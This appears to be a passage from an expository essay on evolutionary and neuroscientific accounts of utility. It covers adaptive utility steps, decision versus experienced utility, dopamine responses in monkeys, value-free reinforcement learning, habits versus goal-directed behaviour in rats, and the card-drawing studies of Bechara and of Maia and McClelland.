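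In Robson and Samuelson's model, the result of the first season shows where the step should be for the second. Before the forager chooses a camp, the best total it can expect is 6, so the step is at 6. If it has a lucky first season and gets 3 rather than 2, the best total it can expect becomes (1.5 × 3) + 3 = 7.5, and the step moves there. Their Proposition 1 describes the best utility functions for an agent whose errors of perception become vanishingly small:

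| Choice | Utility is 1 if total fitness exceeds | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1 + γ)f1* + f2* | 0 |
| Second | (1 + γ)z1 + f2* | 0 |

The asterisks mark the average results of the best choices. The two functions differ only in that the second replaces f1*, the result the forager could have expected from the first season, with z1, the actual result. The second function is the decision utility for the second choice and also the utility the forager experiences at the end. By then the step already accounts for the first season, so the forager's final utility depends only on its luck in the second season and on how much its choices have added to that season's fitness through f2.

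Neither model explains how a brain would move the step. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, propose a rule for a utility function with several small steps. Whenever an outcome falls between two steps, those two move slightly closer together, so the steps gather where outcomes are most common. Nine steps settle near the points that divide the outcomes into ten equally likely groups. An agent that compares two random outcomes will then choose the worse one only 5 per cent of the time. Robson and Robalino simulate what happens when the outcomes permanently improve. Average utility rises sharply, then returns to its original level as the steps adjust, which psychologists call the hedonic treadmill.

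### California

Robson and Samuelson illustrate the gap between decision and experienced utility with a move to California. The first choice is whether to move, and the second is how much time to spend surfing. Suppose someone imagines moving there, finding an unusually good job (s1 = 1) and having slightly disappointing weather (s2 = −0.5). With the same numbers as before, the total is 7, which is above the original step at 6, so the imagined outcome has a decision utility of 1. But once the person has the job, the step moves up to 7.5, so the same outcome has an experienced utility of 0. Someone with bad luck in jobs and good luck with the weather can make the opposite error.

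The gap is smaller on average but doesn't disappear. If both kinds of luck follow a standard normal distribution, a total one standard deviation above the expected total has a decision utility of 1 and an average experienced utility of 0.75. For a total one standard deviation below, the figures are 0 and 0.25. Good outcomes therefore tend to feel less good than the agent anticipated, and bad outcomes less bad.

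The example comes from *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, for which Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to 5, while others predicted the rating of a similar student at another university. After adjustment for demographic differences, the Californians were only 0.01 points more satisfied than the Midwesterners. The Midwestern students predicted a gap of 0.57 points, and the Californian students a gap of 0.64.

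Schkade and Kahneman attribute the mistake to attention. People think about the weather when they compare the two regions, but rarely when they assess their own lives. The detailed ratings support this. Californian students were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate than Midwestern students were with theirs, so living with good weather had not stopped them from appreciating it. Robson and Samuelson's moving step could still be part of the explanation, because it applies to utility as a whole. The survey can't settle this, because it compared different people and didn't follow anyone who moved, and because a rating of one's whole life is a judgement as well as a feeling.

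The two explanations lead to different views of the decision to move. Schkade and Kahneman warn that people may act on mistaken forecasts. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the forecast of future happiness is wrong but the decision is right, at least by the standard of fitness. Robson and Robalino repeat this conclusion in a later survey, arguing that decision utility is the best guide to whether to move and experienced utility is the best guide to what to do after arriving. Robson and Samuelson accept that people have no moral duty to maximise fitness, but they see little reason to make experienced utility the standard instead.

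### An agent that foresees its own feelings

In Robson and Samuelson's model, selection produces an agent that is wrong about its own future feelings. Because this may seem wasteful, they consider what would happen if the agent forecast its experienced utility correctly and based its first choice on that forecast.

Suppose the forager can choose between the best camp and one whose average first-season result is 0.2 lower. The choice affects the forager's second-season prospects only through the fitness it carries over. As before, γ is 0.5 and luck in each season follows a standard normal distribution.

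| | Best camp | Worse camp |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-season fitness | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Average total fitness | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Step for the first choice | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average position of the step for the second choice | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Expected decision utility | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Expected experienced utility | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The worse camp lowers total fitness by 0.3 on average, because the loss of 0.2 also reduces what the forager carries over. With the step fixed at 6, this reduces the chance of success from 0.50 to about 0.43, so a forager guided by decision utility will choose the best camp. By the end of the second season, however, the step has moved down by the same 0.3, and the forager is as likely to be happy as at the best camp. If it cared only about how it would feel at the end, and knew the step would move, it would have no reason to prefer either camp.

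When the first choice does affect prospects in the second season, the foresighted agent has a reason to choose, but it counts only part of what matters. In one of Robson and Samuelson's examples, the agent chooses how much to invest, from 0 to 1. An investment of x lowers fitness by x² in the first season and raises it by 2x in the second if the agent makes the best use of it. If γ is 0.5, the best investment is 2/3, which gives an expected total fitness of about 0.67. A foresighted agent ignores the loss because its later feelings will adjust to it, so it invests the full amount and gets only 0.5.

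In another example, the benefit comes first and the loss later. The best choice gives an expected total of about 0.81, but the foresighted agent ignores the early benefit, avoids the later loss completely and gets 0.25. Robson and Samuelson call such agents "hyper-patient" and predict that people trained to put more weight on experienced utility will appear more patient.

Correct foresight does much less harm in Rayo and Becker's model. Their agent completes a separate project in each period and feels happy or unhappy after each one. In a simple case, its target in each period is its output in the previous period. Suppose it considers a plan that would lower today's output by 0.2. Its expected happiness today would fall from 0.50 to 0.42, but its target tomorrow would also be 0.2 lower, which would raise tomorrow's expected happiness from 0.50 to 0.58. An agent that cares even slightly more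 about today than tomorrow will therefore still do its best. Slacking is worthwhile only if past results have so much weight in later targets that the discounted future gains exceed today's loss.

Foresight is so damaging in Robson and Samuelson's version because the agent considers only how it will feel at the end. If it also enjoyed a good first season, the worse camp would be less attractive. They note that when the first choice affects the second season only through the fitness carried over, selection can base the first utility function on first-season fitness alone. A forager that felt happy whenever its first-season fitness exceeded 2 would have a 0.50 chance of being happy at the best camp and a 0.42 chance at the worse one, so it would choose the best camp even if it forecast all its feelings correctly. This solution fails when a good first choice requires a poor first season, as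 an education often does. The agent then has to compare early losses with later gains, so its utility has to depend on the total.

Selection could also solve the problem if the step responded only to luck. Rayo and Becker consider a target that changes with the underlying conditions but stays the same when the agent slacks. If the forager's second step moved this way, its expected experienced utility at the worse camp would be 0.38 rather than 0.50, and a correct forecast would lead it to the best camp. This isn't possible in Robson and Samuelson's model, because the utility function can respond to first-season fitness but not to the choice behind it, so it can't distinguish a bad choice from bad luck. A real agent might be able to tell them apart. Rayo and Becker suggest that people may use their best reasoning to decide what they could have achieved, then compare their results with that.

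These models differ on whether people know their feelings will adapt. Rayo and Becker think people may be unaware of it, and cite psychological research in which people underestimate how far they will adapt. Robson and Robalino assume that people foresee it correctly when they explain why workers might prefer wages that rise over time. If income keeps growing, the steps in the utility function lag behind it, so each payment is good news on average. A worker who anticipated this would choose the rising wage.

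### Fitness or pleasure

Robson and Samuelson describe both of their utility functions as anticipated pleasure. In their account, the agent's choices lead to some level of fitness, and the resulting chemistry in its brain gives it pleasure. Both functions take total fitness as their input, though, which makes them look like world-state utility functions. If errors of perception are small enough, they note, the agent's choices would look consistent to an observer, and its underlying utility function would appear to be fitness itself. They adopt the pleasure interpretation as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that neuroscience can't yet explain in detail how outcomes more than a few seconds away affect behaviour.

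The mathematics fits two different foragers. One wants a high total and uses the step as a gauge to compare plans. The other wants to feel good at the end and expects to if the total exceeds 6. They choose the same camp and feel the same at the end of the second season, so selection again favours neither.

The two foragers would respond differently if someone explained to them how their feelings adapt. The forager that wants a high total would learn that its gauge will be reset before the second choice, but it would still go to the better camp because that camp gives a higher total. The forager that wants to feel good would learn that both camps offer the same chance of happiness, so it would have no reason to prefer either. The result on correct foresight therefore shows that agents that aim at their future feelings can choose badly if they forecast those feelings correctly, provided that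 the feelings adapt to the results of past choices and that earlier feelings don't make up the difference. It doesn't rule out such agents.

Still, a pleasure-seeking agent depends on a mistake that experience could correct. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated that bad moods were more common than good ones (43 per cent to 32), while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated that good moods were more common (53 per cent to 20). If people can learn from others how feelings adapt, selection would have to prevent a pleasure-seeking agent from learning this or from using it in its decisions, which would be unnecessary for an agent that values the total.

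Anticipation might provide another kind of protection. Read's example is a party invitation, which is exciting to receive and gives the guest something to look forward to. Robson and Samuelson ask whether anticipated utility is itself a feeling of this kind, but don't answer the question. Rayo and Becker assume that everything their agent cares about, including the future, affects how it feels now. Someone might then save for retirement because saving feels good today. If thinking about the best camp feels better because its total is higher, the forager can follow that feeling without forecasting any later one. But if the pleasure of looking forward depends on expecting to be happier later, it would fade once the forager learned that both camps end in the same average happiness.

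The footnote about learning raises another difficulty for the pleasure interpretation, which applies even to an agent that makes no forecasts. Suppose the forager learns by trying each camp many times and recording how it feels at the end of the second season. Its average would approach 0.50 for both camps, so it would never discover which is better. To find out, it would have to compare each total with the original step at 6, even after its feelings had adapted to a new step. It would then find success rates of 0.50 and 0.43, and would need roughly 300 trials of each camp to identify the better one 95 per cent of the time. In this case, the utility the forager learns from can't be the pleasure it feels at the end.

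## What it means to act as if maximising utility

A forager that has learned which camp is best acts as if it knew how camps affect fitness. Economists similarly hold that people choose as if they were maximising a utility function. In 1953, Milton Friedman compared such people to an expert billiard player, an example Hayden and Niv (2021) retell in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. The player makes excellent shots, as if he understood Euclidean geometry in depth, but he need not know any. Geometry still predicts his shots, because a player who often departed from it would miss.

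In revealed preference theory, likewise, a forager that takes honey when it could have had berries counts as preferring honey, whatever went on in its head. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson (not the Samuelson who wrote with Robson) wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Spurrett 2018, *The Descent of Preferences*). Economists kept the word "utility", but most stopped using it for anything in the mind. Some argue, as Hayden and Niv note, that whether utility exists in the brain is not a question for economics.

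The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fits this attitude well, because it starts from preferences and derives the numbers from them. Berries have a utility of 3/4 because the forager is indifferent between them and the walk, not the other way round. One forager might reach that indifference by multiplying and adding, another by following the rule "walk if the chance of honey is better than three in four", and the theorem gives both the same utility function. Robson's converse result about the bandit is a claim of this kind.

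### A utility function for any behaviour

The theory can still be wrong about someone. Hayden and Niv point out that a person who follows a rule of thumb may consistently have circular preferences. If a forager takes honey over berries, berries over tubers, and tubers over honey, no three numbers can represent its choices. But this is true only if a tuber counts as the same outcome whatever else was on offer. If "a tuber when I could have had honey" and "a tuber when I could have had berries" can have different utilities, suitable numbers are easy to find.

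Taken to its limit, this freedom produces a utility function for any behaviour at all. Let h be the forager's whole situation, including everything that has happened to it so far, and let a be any act open to it. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the act the forager takes in h, and 0 otherwise

The forager maximises U whether it feeds its children or walks in circles until it starves. A stone maximises a similar function that gives 1 to falling. No observation could count against U, and U predicts nothing, because we can't fill in its value for a new situation until we see what the forager does there. Hayden and Niv have a related worry about neuroscience. If the value of an apple can change with whatever an animal has just eaten, chosen or looked at, then "value" explains no more than a list of those recent events.

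We can also read U as a function of the forager's internal states, where h is the contents of its memory and senses and a is a command from its brain to its muscles, or as a function of the world, where h is the history of the landscape and a is the movement of the forager's body through it. Both readings fit every choice the forager will ever make, as long as its memory and senses register whatever affects those choices.

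Choices can therefore bear on the domain only if we restrict the functions we are willing to consider, and even then we may need to put the forager in a new situation. Suppose we allow only two things to matter, the sugar in a food, s, and the sweetness of its taste, t, and require one formula to cover every choice:

utility = w × s + (1 − w) × t

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A forager with w = 1 cares only about sugar, and one with w = 0 cares only about taste. In the old surroundings, taste follows sugar exactly, so honey might score 8 on both, berries 3 and tubers 1. Every value of w then gives the three foods utilities of 8, 3 and 1, so we can't infer anything about w from the forager's choices among them, or among gambles on them.

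Now we offer the forager two new foods and make sure it knows what they contain. The sweetener tastes like honey but has no sugar, so its utility is 8(1 − w). The capsule has the sugar of honey but no taste, so its utility is 8w. In each case the alternative is berries, with a utility of 3.

| Sweetener or berries | Capsule or berries | Weight on sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sweetener | Takes the berries | Below 3/8 |
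| Takes the sweetener | Takes the capsule | Between 3/8 and 5/8 |
| Takes the berries | Takes the capsule | Above 5/8 |
| Takes the berries | Takes the berries | No weight fits |

The last row makes the formula testable, because a forager that refused both new foods would refute it. We could keep the formula by adding a dislike of unfamiliar food, and we could test that addition by letting the forager get used to the new foods. But if we added a term for every choice that didn't fit, we would eventually be back at U.

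A forager in the third row still might not value sugar in the world. The formula leaves out other things the forager might value, such as the belief that it has eaten sugar, which is an internal state that would lead to the same choices. To tell these apart, we would have to offer it sugar that it will never know it ate, or a false memory of a meal.

The same caution applies to animals with much simpler behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that moths seem to have a utility for "flying toward the light", presumably because they can't assess the benefits of the resulting contact with other moths. This is harmless as a description of behaviour, but a steering reflex would fit it as well as a liking for light would. Spurrett reserves "preference" for internal states that represent the expected value of outcomes or actions and help an animal select what to do. An animal might have such states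 for only some of its choices. For instance, it could have detailed preferences among foods but switch between feeding and other activities by some other means. The forager's liking for honey could then be real even if nothing in its head corresponds to the larger utility function that an economist would give it.

### Three notions of utility

Robson and Robalino distinguish utility as an analyst's device from utility as brain activity that drives choice. The distinction comes from a classification that Robson and Samuelson proposed in 2024, in which the device is representational utility and the brain activity is substantive utility. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that is also pleasure, so each notion includes the one before. Robson and Robalino argue for substantive utility and propose hedonic utility more tentatively, since they consider the evidence for it less complete.

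Economists stopped at the first notion because a theory that only has to explain choices does not need a quantity in the brain that adds nothing to its predictions. Robson and Robalino reply that the quantity does add something, because the moving steps in the models of adaptation follow from noise in the brain. Someone who treated utility purely as a summary of choices would have no particular reason to expect those steps.

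The classification describes what utility is and doesn't settle whether it ranks internal states or things in the world. Substantive utility could rank an agent's own sensations or its children's meals. Hedonic utility comes closer to the view that agents value their internal states, but pleasure might be what the forager seeks or only the form in which its brain records how good an outcome is.

### Monkeys, juice and dopamine

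Robson and Robalino's main evidence for substantive utility comes from *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014). Stauffer, Lak and Schultz first measured the utility of juice to two rhesus monkeys, using only the monkeys' choices. On each trial, a monkey chose between a guaranteed amount of blackcurrant juice and a gamble that gave either of two amounts with equal probability. The heights of bars on a screen showed the amounts. The monkeys had more than 10,000 trials of training with each gamble.

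The method repeatedly halves the utility scale. Stauffer and colleagues gave the smallest amount, 0.1 ml, a utility of 0 and the largest, 1.2 ml, a utility of 1. They then varied a guaranteed amount until the monkey was indifferent between it and a gamble on those two. On one day this happened at 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. They then used a gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, one between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.75, and so on.

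Both monkeys had an S-shaped curve, which became steeper as the amounts rose from the bottom of the range, ran straight in the middle and flattened towards the top. So they liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when the amounts were large. Stauffer and colleagues then used the curves to predict how the monkeys would value 12 new gambles, and the curves predicted this better than the average amount of juice did. An as-if utility function like this is useful because, unlike U, it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

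The second part of the experiment looked for the same curve in the brain. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Stauffer and colleagues recorded 83 of them while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles:

| Gamble | Average | Surprise if the larger amount arrives | Slope of the utility curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow |
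| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow |

The surprise from the middle gamble produced the strongest response, with an effect size of 1.4, compared with 0.7 for the low gamble and 0.6 for the high one. If the neurons had responded to the volume of juice, all three surprises would have had the same effect. In a further test on 37 other neurons, the monkeys received up to 12 different amounts of juice at unpredictable times. The average response rose with the amount along nearly the same curve as the monkey's utility, with correlations of 0.94 in one animal and 0.97 in the other.

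An economist who says that people avoid risk because each extra unit of reward is worth less to them has observed only their choices, so Stauffer and colleagues call this explanation an "as if" concept. Economic theory did not require neurons to follow the curve derived from those choices, but they did, even when responding to juice that arrived after any choice was over.

The evidence that this activity drives choice is weaker. Stauffer and colleagues recorded the neurons when the monkeys had no choice to make, because it is unclear during a choice which reward an animal is predicting. A simulated learner trained on the recorded responses came to value the riskier of two gambles with the same average more highly, as the monkeys did. An animal could therefore learn its preferences through dopamine, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't show from their data that the utility function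 originates in dopamine neurons. The match also didn't extend to disappointments. When the monkeys received the smaller amount, the responses of the neurons as a group had no significant relation to the slope of the utility curve, perhaps because the neurons fire so slowly at rest that they have little room to slow down.

One result is also hard to reconcile with the models of adaptation. Moving steps would produce an S-shaped curve if medium amounts were the most common. But when Stauffer and colleagues measured utility separately for amounts between 0 and 0.5 ml, they found only the lower part of the original curve. Steps that adapted quickly should have produced a new S within this smaller range, so if the monkeys' utility adapts this way, it must adapt slowly.

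Better evidence about causes comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes where many neurons respond to the value of what is on offer. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that electrical stimulation experiments have shown a causal link between the values encoded there and an animal's choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also reports that stimulation can bias choices, but says that experiments that damaged or silenced the region gave conflicting results.

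### The case against value in the brain

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally computes value. They mean value in a strict sense, a single number for each option, on a scale common to all goods, that the brain works out before comparing the options. They accept that people can do this when they need to, but choosing between an orange and a car doesn't require it. A thirsty person will take the orange, and a person with somewhere to go will take the car. People looking for an apartment may compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are close.

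They argue that the neural evidence is ambiguous because experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. Attention and the vigour of a movement both correlate with it. Even neurons that merely identify the options can look like value neurons, because with only three options in an experiment, some will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst. Preferences can also change when the worth of the goods has not, for instance after mere exposure to one of them. A true value neuron should not respond to such a change, but an experimenter who measures value only through preference has no independent standard for recognising one.

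Hayden and Niv also cite an early study in which orbitofrontal neurons responded to the same option weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. They take this as a sign that the neurons encode the result of a comparison. The finding is good evidence against a fixed common scale, but weaker evidence against substantive utility as Robson and Robalino understand it, because they expect the scale to shift with the range of outcomes. Hayden and Niv mention this kind of adjustment but consider relative preference the simpler explanation.

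They suggest a stricter test. If neurons encode value, a new combination of two cues that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should produce about the same activity as a different cue that signals 0.2 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried it.

Hayden and Niv suggest instead that animals learn directly what to do. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and some algorithms adjust the policy without storing a value for each action. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns this way may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

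Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, review behavioural and neural findings that they think models without stored values explain more simply than models with them. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned to choose the better of two options that sometimes gave a reward, and the better of two that sometimes gave a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one. This fits their having learned "take this one" and "avoid that one", but doesn't fit their having learned what each option was worth. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward. Both models had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the one that learned a policy fitted the mice significantly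 better than the one that learned values.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, who called the search for "true utility" futile in the title of a 2013 paper, objects on different grounds. Fumagalli's *(F)utility Exposed* (2019) argues that attempts to measure utility in the brain face severe conceptual and evidential problems, and that even an accurate measure could not directly inform judgements about welfare or policy. Robson and Robalino could accept this last point, because a signal that drives someone's choices may have little to do with what is good for them.

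### Value for learning and value for acting

Defenders of value reply that an agent can't learn a good policy without it. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, examine the policy-gradient methods that Bennett and colleagues favour. In the simplest of these, the agent acts for a while, adds up the reward that followed each action, and changes its policy by an amount that depends on the total:

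change in policy = learning rate × total reward that followed × direction that makes the action more likely

Suppose a forager has a weight for each of two trees, and its chance of going to the left one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the left weight minus the right. It starts with equal weights, so the chance is 0.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, a visit to the left tree that leads to 3 portions of fruit raises the left weight by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and lowers the right weight by the same amount. The chance of going left rises to 0.57. If the forager had instead visited the right tree and got 1 portion, its chance of going right would have risen to only 0.52. After enough visits the forager will almost always go left, and an observer won't be able to tell from this habit whether the left tree gave 3 portions or 30.

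Fox and Loewenstein point out that the 3 in this calculation is an estimate of the value of going left. The forager uses it once and then discards it, but could not learn without it. They think experiments have obscured this by using tasks that reward every choice immediately, which makes reward and value the same. In a longer task, such as choosing a camp whose benefits come a season later, an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would generally learn a worse policy.

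Fox and Loewenstein don't conclude that the critics are wrong about the brain. Value appears in both kinds of algorithm because both are designed to maximise expected cumulative reward, and it is an open question whether animals do that. If an animal discounts the future in an unusual way, or cares about risk, value in the standard sense may not be well defined. Fox and Loewenstein therefore want researchers to examine those assumptions before arguing about the choice of algorithm.

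*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) similarly distinguishes value at the time of learning from value at the time of decision. One of its arguments is that a policy that has become optimal conveys which actions have the highest expected value. This is true, but it is equally true of anything that behaves optimally for whatever reason, including the billiard player. A better argument is that the running totals of reward do everything that critics say the brain doesn't need to do. They put food and safety on one scale, and they record how much better one course of action is than another.

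Sripada treats rules of thumb in the same way. Someone who compares apartments by rent alone, without calculating the overall value of each, may have learned from experience that this shortcut gives good results for little effort. Across four learning tasks, a model in which people learn the value of each strategy did better than three simpler accounts of how people choose a strategy.

These replies make it hard to believe that a brain could learn well without any measure of how things went. But accepting them means abandoning part of Robson and Robalino's claim, because value that operates only during learning doesn't drive later choices. The reward signal explains how such a forager came to prefer the left tree, but it doesn't settle whether the forager now aims at anything when it sets off, or at what.

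### What a utility signal would leave open

Suppose the critics are wrong, and the firing of certain neurons measures the utility of each option and causes the forager to take the best one. Whatever a forager values, it compares plans using internal states. It could therefore use this firing to choose a plan without valuing the firing itself, just as an owner can use the figures in an account book to decide what to sell without caring about the ink.

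The measurements don't identify what the monkey valued either. Stauffer and colleagues plotted utility against millilitres of juice, the quantity they controlled. Their valve released 0.004 ml per millisecond, so they could have relabelled 0.76 ml as 190 milliseconds of flow, and the curve would have fit every choice just as well. They could also have plotted utility against the strength of any sensation that rose steadily with the volume, adjusting the curve's shape to match. The neurons' activity followed the monkey's utility, but the experiment could not show whether that utility was for the juice or for its taste.

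A neural signal that changes with an animal's internal condition does not show whether the animal values its own states or things in the world. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. We should expect this result if the animal values its internal states, but also if it values nourishment, since a forager that wanted nourishment would have less use for honey after a large meal.

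Researchers who agree that the brain computes utility disagree about whether it assigns utility to goods, such as honey, or to actions, such as reaching for honey. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, argues that the assumptions of the action-based model are necessary to explain real decisions. Either model could be true of both a forager that wants honey for its taste and one that wants it to feed its children.

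Recordings could still narrow the possibilities if an experimenter also gave the forager the right choices. Spurrett notes that artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. A strong response to a sweetener is therefore as ambiguous as a dog's drinking antifreeze, unless the forager knows that the sweetener contains no sugar. An experimenter could offer a forager that knows this a choice between the sweetener and sugar it can't taste. If its response to the sweetener stays strong and it keeps choosing the sweetener, it probably doesn't value sugar much, unless it is acting from habit. If the response weakens and it switches to the sugar, taste can't be all it values, though it might still value the belief that it has eaten well.

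## Choosing well without understanding why

A forager that keeps choosing a sweetener it knows to be free of sugar may want the taste, or it may be repeating a choice that used to be rewarded. Its choices are evidence of what it values only if it makes them to bring about some outcome, and an agent can choose very well without aiming at any outcome. Suppose a forager walks to the same fig tree every morning. It could be in any of four conditions, which we can tell apart only after it learns that the figs have rotted.

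| Condition | Why the forager walks to the tree | What happens when it learns the figs have rotted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | It inherited a tendency to approach trees of that shape | It still walks to the tree |
| Learned habit | Its earlier walks there ended in figs | It still walks to the tree, until enough walks end badly |
| Model of consequences | It expects the walk to lead to figs, and it wants figs | It goes somewhere else |
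| Explicit account | It can say that it goes there for figs | It can say that the walk is now pointless, whether or not it stops |

An agent's model and its explanation of its choices can exist separately. A rat may plan even though it can't explain anything, and a person's explanation of a choice can leave out what produced it.

### Learning with and without a model

Habits and plans correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an agent's choice in terms of the states it can be in, the actions open to it, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the immediate worth of each state. A model-free learner records how well each action has turned out and favours those with the best record, without estimating the chance that they lead to any particular state. The Q-learning agent on the grid, with its hunger and thirst, was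 model-free. A model-based learner estimates where its actions lead and what it will find there, and works out each action's value from these estimates when it has to choose.

Suppose a forager can take a left or a right path. The left path leads to the valley 70 per cent of the time, but on other days a flooded stream forces the forager up to the ridge. The right path leads to the ridge 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the valley. At first, the forager thinks it has a 0.5 chance of finding honey in either place. One morning it takes the left path, the flood forces it up to the ridge, and it finds honey there.

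A model-free forager credits the left path. If it moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards success, the value of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the value of going right stays at 0.5, so the next day it goes left again. A model-based forager credits the ridge, and raises its estimate for the ridge from 0.5 to 0.6. It then calculates:

value of left = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

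value of right = (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

It goes right, although it has never found honey that way.

Psychologists use a laboratory version of this problem, the two-step task, to study how people learn. As *Active inference and the two-step task* explains, a model-free learner tends to repeat a choice that ended in a reward, whichever transition led there, while a model-based learner tends to repeat it only if the usual transition occurred. People often seem to do some of each. But *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a clinical study that used the task, cites earlier work in which people relied mostly on a model after a story about magic carpets explained all the rules. So some of the apparently model-free choices probably came from people who had the wrong model of the task, just as a forager would go left again if it believed its luck depended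 on the path.

According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a model-free learner needs little computation because it only looks up stored values, but when the world changes it can't adjust until it has directly experienced the results. Planning adjusts quickly but takes much more computation. *Putting desire on a budget* adds that a stored value is inscrutable, since the animal can't examine how it came about. A forager that has only the number 0.6 for the left path can't tell whether honey or water produced it, so the number doesn't help it choose when it is thirsty and has had enough honey. Even so, stored values like this are all a forager needs to return to the best of three camps, and so to act as if it knew Robson and Samuelson's functions f1 and f2.

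### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested a case like the rotten figs. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the lever food and a control group averse to the free food. When they put the rats back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything, the first group pressed less than the control group.

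No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by pressing that the lever led to food they now disliked. They had acquired the aversion separately, so a stored record of how well pressing had turned out would have been as favourable as before. The control group also had an aversion, which Adams and Dickinson later confirmed was about as strong. The difference between the groups therefore depended on which food the lever used to produce, and the rats must have remembered this.

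Other rats fail the devaluation test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much as rats without one while no pellets came, but pressed less once it delivered pellets again. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews the conditions that produce such habits. Repetition contributes, but the amount needed varies widely. When rats can press whenever they like, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough. In one of Bouton's experiments, the lever worked only while a tone sounded, and the rats still passed the test after about 1,054 rewarded presses.

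The predictability of the reward seems to explain part of this difference. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half the tones kept pressing for the sake of the pellet. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its result is certain. This explanation is incomplete, because rats formed a habit either way when the signal was the lever sliding into the box instead of a tone. Even after a habit has formed, an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make an animal sensitive to the outcome again.

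To pass the test, the rat also has to know that the food has lost its value, as well as remember what the lever does. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which an injection made rats ill once, after a session of pressing for sucrose. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again after the illness later pressed less. The psychologist Robert Rescorla, however, found that a single illness was enough to reduce pressing without further tasting.

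Balleine and his co-authors thought the two results might differ because of how close each action was to the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Immediately after the sucrose session, they gave eight rats an injection that made them ill. Another eight got the injection six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats were made ill straight after the session. Those that then tasted sucrose again performed the first action less often than those that had tasted only water. An animal can thus know what its action leads to but still give the result an outdated value.

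### What the card players knew

People can say what they know, so experimenters can compare their choices with their explanations. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks for play money. Every card won $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carried a loss. Losses averaged $1,250 per ten cards in the $100 decks and $250 in the $50 decks. On average, then, a player lost $250 for every ten cards drawn from a $100 deck and gained $250 for every ten from a $50 deck. The game ended after 100 cards, but the players didn't know this in advance.

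The researchers stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. On average, players had a hunch about which decks were risky by about card 50, and those who could eventually explain why did so by about card 80. The researchers reported that players began to favour the good decks before they had a hunch. Players' skin also conducted electricity slightly better, a sign of emotional arousal, just before they drew from a bad deck. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

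Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that such open questions had missed much of what the players knew. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, give its expected result and the size and frequency of its losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to keep to one. They also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. They did this because the fixed order of the cards made the $100 decks do better early on. One of those decks paid out nine times before its first loss, so drawing from it at that stage was sensible given the evidence.

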